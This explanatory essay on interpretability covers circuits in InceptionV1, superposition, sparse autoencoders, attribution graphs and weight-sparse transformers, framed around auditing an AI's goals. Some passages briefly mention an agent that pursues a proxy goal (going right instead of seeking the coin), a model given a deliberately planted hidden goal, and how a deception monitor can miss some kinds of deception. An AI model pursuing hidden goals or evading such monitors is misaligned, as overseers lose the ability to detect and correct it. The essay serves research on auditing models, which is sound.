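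Other operations between the weights can matter too. While preparing the study that found the missing curve detectors, Gorton discovered that a widely used conversion of InceptionV1 to another software library handled one normalization step slightly differently, which significantly changed the model's behaviour.

### How the network detects a curve

The curve detectors in mixed3b depend mainly on simpler detectors for curves and lines in the preceding layer. In the grid of weights connecting an early curve detector to a full curve detector of the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, surrounded by weights that are slightly negative or near zero. The full detector responds most strongly when the early detector is activated all along this arc by short pieces of curve tangent to it. An early detector of the opposite orientation has negative weights along the arc. When the early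 and full detectors differ slightly in orientation, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc that better matches the early detector.

A simplified detector with invented numbers shows how this works. It receives input from three positions along an arc. At each position, the weight is 0.5 from an early detector of the same orientation and −0.4 from one of the opposite orientation. The constant is −1.

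| Image | Same-orientation activations | Opposite-orientation activations | Total before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching curve | 3, 4, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 5 − 0 − 1 = 4 | 4 |
| Opposed curve | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 4, 3 | 0 − 4 − 1 = −5 | 0 |
| Busy texture | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 3 − 2.4 − 1 = −0.4 | 0 |

The negative weights don't change the output for the opposed curve, because the constant alone would keep the neuron inactive. They matter for the texture, which contains fragments of curves in both orientations. Without them, the total would be 3 − 1 = 2, and the neuron would respond to an image with no clear curve.

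Curve detectors for different orientations have much the same weights, rotated to match. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues show this in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020), using four detectors oriented 90 degrees apart. The early detector of the same orientation excites each full detector, and the early detector of the opposite orientation inhibits it. The arc of weights rotates with the full detector's orientation. The researchers chose these four for their clean weights and even spacing, so the rest of the family is presumably less tidy.

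Later neurons combine curves into circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) tested part of this account with a different method, an automatic procedure that removes weights while preserving a chosen neuron's response. It applied the procedure to a circle-detecting neuron, using test images of quarter-circle arcs that varied in radius and angle. The neuron's responses to arcs at different angles depended on separate sets of weights, but its responses to arcs of different sizes at the same angle depended on the same set. This is roughly what one would expect if the circle detector combines arc detectors that each tolerate a range of sizes.

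### Dog heads that face left or right

The curve circuit spans two layers and involves simple shapes. Olah and colleagues also traced a circuit for dogs' heads through four layers. Over three of these layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each stage, neurons in one pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other, which sharpens the contrast between the two cases. Both pathways then excite neurons that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

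The positions of the weights also make sense. Some neurons in the pathways respond to a head joined to a neck, and their weights from the head detectors are positive only on the side where the head should be. Where the two pathways join, the regions of positive weights extend from the centre in different directions for left-facing and right-facing heads, so the snout is at the same point in both cases.

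Because the pathways inhibit each other, the circuit behaves a little like the logical operation XOR, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Suppose each pathway's activation falls by 0.8 times the activation of the other, and the final neuron adds up what remains. If the left pathway starts at 4 and the right at 0, the final neuron receives 4. If both start at 4, each falls to 4 − 3.2 = 0.8, and the final neuron receives only 1.6. Twice as much evidence for a dog produces less than half the response because the evidence is split between left and right.

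A simpler network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, and the team was somewhat surprised that training had produced something more orderly. They acknowledged that parts of the head also affect the final neurons through more direct routes that bypass the two pathways, so the account describes only the most striking part of the computation.

### Patterns that recur

A circuit motif is an abstract pattern that appears in many circuits. Olah and colleagues borrowed the idea from systems biology, where researchers look for such patterns in networks of genes that regulate one another. The dog-head circuit is an example of "unioning over cases", in which the network detects several versions of something separately and then combines them. Another motif is superposition, which they illustrated with a car detector whose output the next layer spreads over neurons that mostly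 detect dogs. A researcher who recognizes a motif has a good first guess about how an unfamiliar circuit works.

The curve detectors exhibit the motif of equivariance. A function f is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output in a corresponding way:

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

For curve detectors, x is the image around a point, f(x) is the list of ten activations at that point, and g is a rotation. Rotating the image by one step should therefore shift the activations one place along the list. The model's curve detectors do this only approximately, because their orientations are unevenly spaced.

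Rotation is one of several transformations in InceptionV1. Circle detectors come in many sizes, with the small ones in early layers and the large ones in later layers. Colour detectors form families that differ in hue. In the middle of the network, rotated copies become less common and mirrored pairs more so, including pairs of dog-snout detectors. The weights have a matching symmetry. If T is the transformation, then

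W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

so the weight between two curve detectors depends on the angle between them and not on where each one points. Once a researcher has worked out one member of the family, she has a good description of the others.

To test whether they had correctly identified families of rotated neurons in InceptionV1, the team trained a new network on ImageNet, forcing half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and making the other half insensitive to rotation. They predicted that similar families would form, and they found counterparts of the families that detect curves, boundaries, sharp protruding curves and the direction of fur. The network classified images very badly because they had not tried to tune it, but the result still supports their account of the features. It is weaker evidence about circuits, because the network's design guaranteed the symmetry of the weights.

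There may be a mathematical reason for such symmetries. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a network as a whole is equivariant, some choice of its parameters computes the same function with every layer equivariant too. The proof assumes that the network's function determines its parameters in a suitable sense. The result fits mirrored dog heads fairly well, since a mirrored photograph of a dog should get the same label, but it fits rotation less well, because a network trained on upright photographs may not recognize an upside-down dog.

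Treating the members of a family as separate features may itself be a simplification. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that InceptionV1's curve neurons, and the curve features that sparse autoencoders find, give a fragmented view of one continuous variable, the orientation of the curve. Its researchers used a method that learns small groups of directions instead of single ones. One group was active for curves of every orientation and represented the angle θ by its position on a closed loop. They split the loop into simpler components that repeat at different rates. The component made of cos 2θ and sin 2θ has the same value at θ and θ + 180°, so it cannot distinguish a curve from the same curve turned upside down, as the component made of cos θ and sin θ can. The researchers found that some neurons that respond equally at opposite angles read from the 2θ component. On this view, the ten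 curve neurons sample a single variable, and a diagram with ten nodes describes the circuit accurately but in more detail than necessary.

### Predicting what an edit will do

An attractive diagram can still be wrong about how the network works. Olah and colleagues proposed testing an account of a circuit by predicting the effect of a weight edit, and the simplified curve detector above shows how this would work. If someone sets the three weights of −0.4 to zero, the output for the busy texture should rise from 0 to 2, and the output for the matching curve should stay at 4. If the matching curve's output changes, or the texture's does not, the diagram's account is wrong.

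A claim about a circuit read from the weights can be falsified because it specifies which number should change, by how much, and on which images. The broader claim that "the network recognizes dogs by their heads" specifies none of these, so its supporters can reconcile it with almost any result. For a small enough circuit, the prediction can be calculated with arithmetic.

Olah and colleagues planned to test their theory of the dog-head circuit by editing its weights. In his talk, Olah reported that one such edit, removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks, caused the network to misclassify animals facing right, which is the kind of error the two-pathway account predicts. The account also predicts that the edited network should do much better with animals facing left. This comparison matters because damage to almost any useful neuron will cause some mistakes, but a selective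 failure is much harder to explain if the pathways are not separate.

An edit reveals only the effects that researchers measure. If the detector also contributes to a rare, unrelated response, a test with photographs of animals will miss it. Edits could still help test claims about an agent's goals. If an agent uses a certain feature to choose its actions, changing that feature's outgoing weights should change those actions. Researchers later made edits of this kind to a game-playing agent.

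### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

The most demanding check was to rebuild the circuit. Olah and colleagues called this a "cleanroom reimplementation", a term for rebuilding software from a description of what it does, without copying its code. For *Curve Circuits*, Olah set the weights of an artificial network by hand, and Cammarata then extended it. A small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers leading up to the curve detectors. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, too many to choose one at a time, so the program generated them from rules.

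*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) quotes the researchers' summary of the algorithm: "Gabor filters evolve into proto-lines, which assemble into lines and early curves". The early curves and lines then combine into full curves. A Gabor filter is a small striped pattern of weights that responds to edges at a particular angle. At each later stage, the network places simpler shapes along the outline of a more complex one. The fact that so many weights can be described so briefly is some evidence that they implement a real algorithm.

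The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves much as the natural ones did, across a range of radii and orientations. Rabiza, a philosopher of science, concludes that the team correctly broke this part of InceptionV1 into its working components. He places the experiment in a tradition of explanation familiar from biology, in which scientists divide a system into parts, work out what each part does, and sometimes reassemble the parts in a model to see whether it behaves like the original.

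The match supports a somewhat weaker conclusion than Rabiza's. It shows that the algorithm can produce roughly the right responses to drawings, but not that InceptionV1 uses nothing else, since different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. The team had read the algorithm from the natural weights, so a coincidence is unlikely, but their copy left things out. The natural detectors respond to curves in photographs with many colours and textures, and the hand-written ones were not robust to these. The missing weights must account for some of that difference. A harder test would be to put the copy into InceptionV1 and check that accuracy is unchanged, as Goh's drop-in standard requires.

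The experiment remains unusually good evidence by the standards of interpretability research because it could easily have failed. If the researchers had misunderstood how early curves combine, the artificial neurons would have responded at the wrong angles or not at all. To test an explanation of an agent's objective in a comparable way, someone would have to write a policy from that explanation alone and check that it makes the same choices as the original agent in situations new to both.

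### Whether other networks learn the same circuits

The work of reading one network would be easier to justify if the results applied to others. In 2020 Olah and colleagues showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image classifiers with different designs: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They had also seen a few low-level features form in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs. By their own standard, researchers would still have to show first that the same features form in many models, and then that the same pattern of weights connects them.

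Two neurons can have correlated activations without computing the same thing. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies, for example, would respond to many of the same photographs. This limits what one can conclude from *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), which compared five copies of the language model GPT-2 trained separately from scratch. It defined a universal neuron as one whose activations correlate highly with those of a neuron in the other models. Such neurons appeared early in training and became more common. Over 80% of them were still universal at later stages, though this figure is not the share of all neurons that are universal.

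Small networks allow closer comparisons. One popular task is modular addition, which works like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 when numbers wrap around at 12. Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks trained on the same data had learned entirely different circuits for this task. If that happens with clock arithmetic, a language model might contain many unrelated circuits for a single skill. But *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) found that the neurons' totals before ReLU form the same geometric shapes in networks that had seemed to differ. Its researchers concluded only that universality might still be true. The disagreement is partly about how similar two mechanisms must be to count as the same circuit, which the data cannot settle.

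*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a preprint about small language models, proposes a criterion. Two networks have the same features if rotating one network's activations makes its directions match the other's. Such rotations can leave a calculation unchanged. If h is a row of activations, W is the next set of weights and R is a rotation, then

(hR)(RᵀW) = hW

so a network with rotated activations and compensating weights produces the same result from different numbers. The paper predicts that activations will look alike across networks after alignment but that individual weights will differ, and its own experiments agree. This is unwelcome news for circuits analysis, which reads individual weights. InceptionV1 may be a more favourable case, since ReLU acts on each neuron separately and rotating the activations before it would usually change the result.

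Some features found in artificial networks resemble those in animal brains. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* notes that neuroscientists had already found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals, and *Structuring Sparsity* compares how InceptionV1 and two early visual areas of the brain represent orientation. These similarities suggest that natural images favour certain features in very different learning systems, but researchers already knew to look for them. Olah and colleagues thought that a feature found first in artificial networks and only later in brains would be much stronger evidence, and some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

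*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, finds support for a weak form of universality, in which similar features and circuits recur across models and tasks. If only this form is true, even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to another. An auditor could then use earlier work to decide what to look for in a new model, but she would still have to read its weights from scratch.

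### Shared features and different goals

Even strong universality of perceptual features would reveal little about goals. Networks may converge on curve detectors because images are full of curves and many tasks require distinguishing shapes. Nothing similar forces agents to converge on one goal when several goals earn the same reward. In the platform game where the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that just goes right both need to detect walls, gaps and enemies, so their visual layers could match neuron for neuron.

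Both agents could even have the same coin detector. In one agent, it might connect with a weight of 0.6 to a neuron that favours moving towards the coin, and in the other with a weight close to zero. The difference in goals would lie in a few outgoing weights and in whatever later layers do with them. The evidence for universality concerns features for vision, language and arithmetic, and none of it compares agents' goals.

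Agents may not even learn perceptual features similar to those in image classifiers. In his 2020 talk, Olah said that some models, including reinforcement-learning agents trained on Atari games, seemed largely not to learn features that correspond to meaningful properties of the input, whereas ImageNet classifiers did. He listed the reason for this difference as an open question. An auditor may therefore find an agent's neurons harder to interpret than InceptionV1's, even before trying to identify the agent's objective.

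### What it costs to read a network

The Clarity team had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons by March 2020. In his talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in early vision. If early vision means the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers, the team understood only about a quarter of the rest well. Any feature resembling a goal would presumably be in those later layers. Olah added that no one yet completely understood any non-trivial neural network.

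This is the basis of Filan's objection in his review of *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. He granted that the Clarity team's later work had revealed something about the internals of AI systems, but noted that it had involved inspecting all the weights and neurons by hand, "an approach that I do not expect to scale". Arithmetic supports his doubt, since doubling the number of neurons in each of two adjacent layers quadruples the number of pairs between them.

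Kathleen Creel, a philosopher whom Rabiza discusses, made the related objection in 2020 that a map of a system's components is of little use when the components are as small, simple and numerous as neurons. Rabiza replies that researchers can work with larger units, such as circuits. This is a fair reply where large families of neurons repeat the same design, as in early vision. He also concedes that breaking a model into components does not guarantee that researchers will understand the high-level rules that govern it, and people would normally describe a goal at that level.

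Convolution already reduces the work of reading a network, because researchers can study one neuron where a brain would have tens of thousands of copies at different positions. The Clarity team hoped that designing networks with more symmetries would reduce the complexity of early vision by another factor of ten. They also acknowledged that finding families of similar neurons takes considerable effort, and that the general description of a family may miss exceptions in individual neurons. Those exceptions could matter more to an auditor than the general description.

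For larger models, Olah suggested grouping circuits into a hierarchy or studying only the differences between a new network and one that researchers already understood, which Goh had explored in unpublished work. More people could also help. At the time of the talk, around ten researchers were working on circuits, and the project's online discussion channel had over 300 members, about 20 of them active. The channel had grown to over 600 members by the time *Curve Circuits* appeared. Volunteers could divide up the 10,000 neurons of an image classifier, but dividing the work this way would hardly be practical for the models that most concern safety researchers.

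The pruning study suggests that automation can find circuits faster than people can, but someone still has to interpret them. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a method that removes one feature and measures which activations in the next layer change most, so researchers do not have to judge the connection from the weights. The paper attributes the limited success of the original circuits work in later layers to the number of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Spending more time inspecting the weights would not have solved this problem, because a weight from such a neuron has no single meaning.

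## Neurons with several meanings and the features learned to replace them

Unit 55 of mixed4e, a layer in the later half of InceptionV1, responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues found no sign of a subtle visual property that these share. The unit's feature visualizations contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, as separate things. The unit is therefore polysemantic, unlike the dog-head detector, which responds to heads facing either way, two cases of a single concept.

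Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that can't be considered individually. Suppose that unit 55 had a weight of 0.6 to a later neuron that responded to both garages and kittens. Training might have made the weight positive because car fronts are evidence of garages or because cats' faces are evidence of kittens, and the weight would be 0.6 in both cases. Editing the weight would not separate these explanations either, because it would change every pairing at once.

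The same ambiguity would make it hard to identify a model's objective. If one neuron in a platform-game agent responded both to coins and to the wall at the end of the level, a strong weight from it to "move right" would be consistent with the agent seeking either coins or the wall.

### A clean car detector that the next layer breaks up

Olah and colleagues found a case in InceptionV1 where neurons are polysemantic even though the network has learned to tell the things they respond to apart. A neuron in mixed4c detects cars, and its weights make it respond to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such neuron. The car detector's outgoing weights instead spread its signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

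The network had already isolated the concept of a car before mixing it with dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear at the same place in a photograph, so the pattern of activity across several neurons is usually enough for a later layer to distinguish them. They described polysemantic neurons as "in some sense, deliberate", though nobody designed them. The car circuit is a single example, and it shows that the mixing happens but not why training favours it. The reason is easier to see in a much smaller network.

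### Three features in two neurons

Take a layer with two neurons and three features, A, B and C. With one neuron per feature, the layer has room for only two of them. But a feature can also be a direction, and two neurons define a plane, in which three directions can point 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The numbers in brackets are the activations that each feature produces in the two neurons. Neither neuron has a single meaning any more. For example, an activation of −0.5 in the first neuron could come from B or C.

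The next layer detects a feature by multiplying the two activations by that feature's coordinates and adding the results. If only A is active, the reading for A is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the readings for B and C are both −0.5. The false readings for B and C are called interference. ReLU sets both to zero, leaving the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

If A and B are both active, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87). A and B then each read 0.5 instead of 1, and C reads −1, which ReLU sets to 0. If all three are active, their directions cancel, and the activations are the same as when none is active. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually inactive.

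We can calculate how sparse the features must be. Suppose that each feature is independently either absent (0) or fully present (1), and that the error is the squared difference between the true value and the reading. The network could represent A and B with one neuron each and leave out C. It could represent A and B as +1 and −1 on one neuron and use the other for C. Or it could use the triangle.

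| Arrangement | Average error if each feature is present 60% of the time | 20% of the time | 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore C | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| A and B opposed, C separate | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| Triangle | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.004 |

Leaving one feature out works best when the features are common. When they are rare, collisions hardly ever happen, so the triangle reduces the error to less than a tenth of what it would be if the network left out C.

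Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training finds such arrangements without help. Their network compresses a list x of n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that the network assigns to one feature. In the training data, each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, and the loss gave more weight to errors on important features. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. A network trained with each feature absent 80% of the time stored four features as two opposed pairs. At 90%, the directions of all five features formed a pentagon.

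Without the final ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues explain this with an approximate formula for the loss of the linear version:

loss ≈ Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum falls as the network represents more features at full length. The second rises whenever two directions overlap, and in a linear network this increase always outweighs the gain from an extra feature. With ReLU and one feature active at its full value, each overlap term becomes ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)². A negative overlap then adds nothing to the sum, and a slightly negative constant b makes the terms for small positive overlaps zero too.

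A space with n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so a real layer, with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, has a great many of them. Elhage and colleagues therefore suspected that an ordinary network is a noisy imitation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. But they thought there was a good chance that the neat geometry was partly peculiar to their model, and said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

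A network that uses superposition may still leave some features out. *Emergent phases of superposition*, a theoretical study from 2026, distinguishes full representation from a partial phase, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions but still leaves out others. According to *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), interference also becomes substantial as a toy network stores more features. If a researcher fails to find a concept in a network, the concept may therefore be absent, or it may be present but heavily obscured by interference.

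Olah and colleagues had suggested two possible remedies in 2020, before anyone had demonstrated the cause this clearly. Researchers might "unfold" a trained network into one with pure features, or train networks that never become polysemantic.

### Unfolding a layer with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the larger network's features from the smaller network's activations. It rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of learned directions dᵢ, each multiplied by the activation fᵢ of one learned feature:

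x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

There are more learned features than neurons, often several times more, but only a few should be active on any one input. An encoder, which is a layer of weights followed by ReLU or something similar, calculates the fᵢ from x. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions together to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalizes inaccuracy and the second penalizes activity, and the researcher chooses λ to set the balance between them. It would be more natural to penalize the number of active features. But that number moves in jumps, so it gives the training algorithm no indication of which small change would help.

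Penalizing the total activity makes the autoencoder underestimate how active each feature is. If a feature's true activation is 1 and its direction has length 1, the loss for an estimated activation f is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the estimate is 0.9. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. One keeps only the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, and another learns a separate threshold for each feature.

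Gorton used the basic kind of autoencoder to find the curve features in the gaps between InceptionV1's curve detectors. She trained it on part of mixed3b and gave it eight times as many features as that part has neurons. The training data were activations sampled at ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. Most positions show background and produce little activity, so Gorton sampled the strongly active ones more often.

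The autoencoders also split up neurons that the Clarity team had found hard to classify. One early-layer neuron that the team could not categorize contributed to features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex striped patterns. A boundary detector that responded more strongly to fur on one side split into a general boundary feature and a fur boundary feature at the same angle.

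The neuron that responds to curves at two very different angles separated less cleanly, mainly into three features: one for each curve, and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of λ. As λ rose, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also means that the list of features depends on a setting the researcher picks.

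InceptionV1 divides each of its later layers into parallel branches. Gorton had trained autoencoders on one branch at a time to save computation, expecting each feature to stay within a branch. But in a further experiment on the whole of mixed3b, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the branch being studied, so training on single branches had missed some features. Gorton called the paper "a very early report" and gave examples without a systematic count. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* adds examples of superposition across layers, which an autoencoder trained on a single layer cannot undo.

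### From learned features to a circuit in a language model

A circuit includes the connections between features, and the largest effort to connect learned features has been in language models. These are mostly transformers, which work differently from image classifiers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, at each token's position. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its results back. Attention heads copy information from one position to another. The neurons are in blocks called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on one position at a time. At the end, the model gives every possible next token a score called a logit.

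Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLPs with something easier to read. They used a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder reproduces the activations it receives, but a transcoder receives an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, with a small number of active features in between. It therefore stands in for the computation itself. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP there and at every later layer:

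ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)a(1) + D(2→ℓ)a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)a(ℓ)

Here ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ, a(1) is the list of feature activations at layer 1, and D(1→ℓ) contains the weights from those features to layer ℓ. A feature that the original model passes unchanged through many layers then appears once in the diagram rather than once per layer. The researchers trained transcoders with up to 10 million features on a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from their employer, Anthropic.

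Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the result. The mismatches occurred partly because small errors at one layer grow in later layers.

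To get closer to the original model, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and record what it does. Then, at every layer and position, they add the exact difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction to the replacement model. They also freeze the recorded attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between positions, and the recorded divisors that the model uses to keep its activations at a standard scale. These corrections and frozen values guarantee that the replacement model's output matches the original's exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, notes that the match holds only for the given input because the corrections differ for every input.

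Freezing these parts makes the effect of one feature on another linear, so the researchers can draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate output tokens, and the corrections, which appear as error nodes. The edge from a source s to a target t is

A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s → t) is the combined weight of all the direct routes between them. The edges into a feature add up to its total before the threshold. Suppose that one source has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, another has an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.2, and an error node contributes 0.9. The total is 2 − 0.6 + 0.9 = 2.3. More than a third of it comes from a node that has no description and no incoming edges, so the trail ends there.

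About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning program keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. It typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. This leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and researchers then group similar features by hand.

In one example from *Circuit Tracing*, the prompt introduces the invented "National Digital Analytics Group" and ends after the first letter of its acronym. The 18-layer model completes it with "DAG". In the simplified graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features for producing that word's initial in the right place, and these lead to a feature for saying "DAG". Other features represent being in the middle of an acronym that begins with N. The word "National" has almost no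 influence in the graph. The researchers think it acts mainly by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to, which the graph cannot show because they froze the attention patterns.

That omission is serious in a method meant to explain how a model reaches its output, because the graph shows what information moved without showing why the model moved it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of pairs of features. Researchers at OpenAI regard this as progress but say the explanations seldom reduce to simple circuits, because the attention heads themselves share work in superposition.

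The local replacement model must agree with the original on its prompt, so their agreement is not evidence that the graph is right. Ameisen and colleagues test a graph by changing a feature's activation in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. They report that the results generally match the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations. The Clarity team proposed the same kind of test using weight edits, but theirs was stricter because they hoped to predict exact numbers.

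An attribution graph also covers much less than the team's original circuits did, because it describes a single prompt, while a weight between two of InceptionV1's neurons is the same for every photograph. Ameisen and colleagues also examined the transcoder's weights, which apply to all prompts, but found them harder to interpret because many reflect interference between features that are rarely active together. They did manage to interpret the weights involved in adding small numbers. Anthropic's researchers have drawn attribution graphs for a model with a deliberately planted goal, but one graph shows how the model produced one token, and a goal is supposed to guide a model across many situations.

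### Training a network with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI took the other route that Olah and colleagues had foreseen, changing how they train the model to avoid the extra layer of interpretation that learned features add. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they object that learned features make circuits readable by hiding computations that researchers only partly understand, so the circuits may reflect the researchers' abstractions as well as the model's mechanism.

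Their models resemble GPT-2 and are trained on Python code. After each training step, the program sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. It keeps every weight at first, then gradually fewer, until only about one in a thousand is nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily take part in many unrelated computations, and spreading a concept over many neurons would use up connections needed elsewhere.

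The researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue some code. For each task, another program searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task well, with every other node frozen at its average activation. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

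One of these circuits decides whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the output of the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the output of the second to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model produces.

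The circuit does the task almost perfectly when the researchers freeze the rest of the model, and the model does it badly when they freeze only the circuit. Nine of the 41 edges between the parts involved matter, which is a reasonable share of the connections someone would have to inspect without knowing the task.

A second circuit, which determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, provided a better test of the researchers' understanding. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding text, and applies a threshold. The average falls as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. They had predicted this failure on unfamiliar inputs from the mechanism alone, which is what an auditor would hope to do with a model's aims.

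These results come from favourable cases. The team chose three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took a researcher about a day each. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components that the short description leaves out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced this circuit without examples of the task. Some nodes in the more complex circuits are still polysemantic, though much less so than in dense models. Freezing nodes at their average is an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful to the model.

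The larger obstacle is the amount of computation required. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of the same ability, for both training and use. Gao and colleagues have not scaled sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they do not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted. In a forum post also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a member of the team says the main ambition is a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and that such a model could help build a general theory of how language models work.

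The team has also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at every layer. In one experiment, the researchers changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar edit to a channel that tracks whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or goal-seeking. This would take less work than explaining the whole model, but researchers would have to know which inputs bring out the goal.

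### What counts against learned features

Most work on large models still relies on learned features, because sparse training cannot produce models that large. The most obvious objection to these features is that they leave out part of the model's computation. When a replacement model disagrees with the original on half of the test prompts, the missing computation is in the error, and nobody knows what it does. Anyone trying to show that a model lacks a goal would have to account for this error.

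A deeper worry is that the autoencoder's loss rewards compact descriptions, which may not be the ones the network uses. In the triangle of features, when A and B are both active, the layer's activations are (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder can describe this as A and B at 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. If it has a spare feature that points in exactly that direction, it can give an equally accurate description for a penalty of λ. If A and B occur together often enough, training will favour a feature for the combination, even if nothing later in the network uses the combination as a unit.

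*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a similar problem that occurs in practice, called feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over its direction. For example, a feature for animals might not activate on pictures of dogs because the autoencoder also has a dog feature. An auditor who monitored a general feature for deception could therefore miss the kinds of deception that have their own features.

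The same review lists feature splitting and instability between random seeds among the known failures. In feature splitting, one feature in a small autoencoder becomes several narrower ones in a larger autoencoder. Instability means that two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features if they have different seeds, which set the random numbers training starts from. These failures would matter little if researchers wanted only a convenient summary. But the Clarity team claimed that features are the fundamental units of a network, which is hard to maintain if the features change with the autoencoder's size or seed. InceptionV1's curve features raise the same doubt, since *Structuring Sparsity* treats them as fragments of a single continuous variable.

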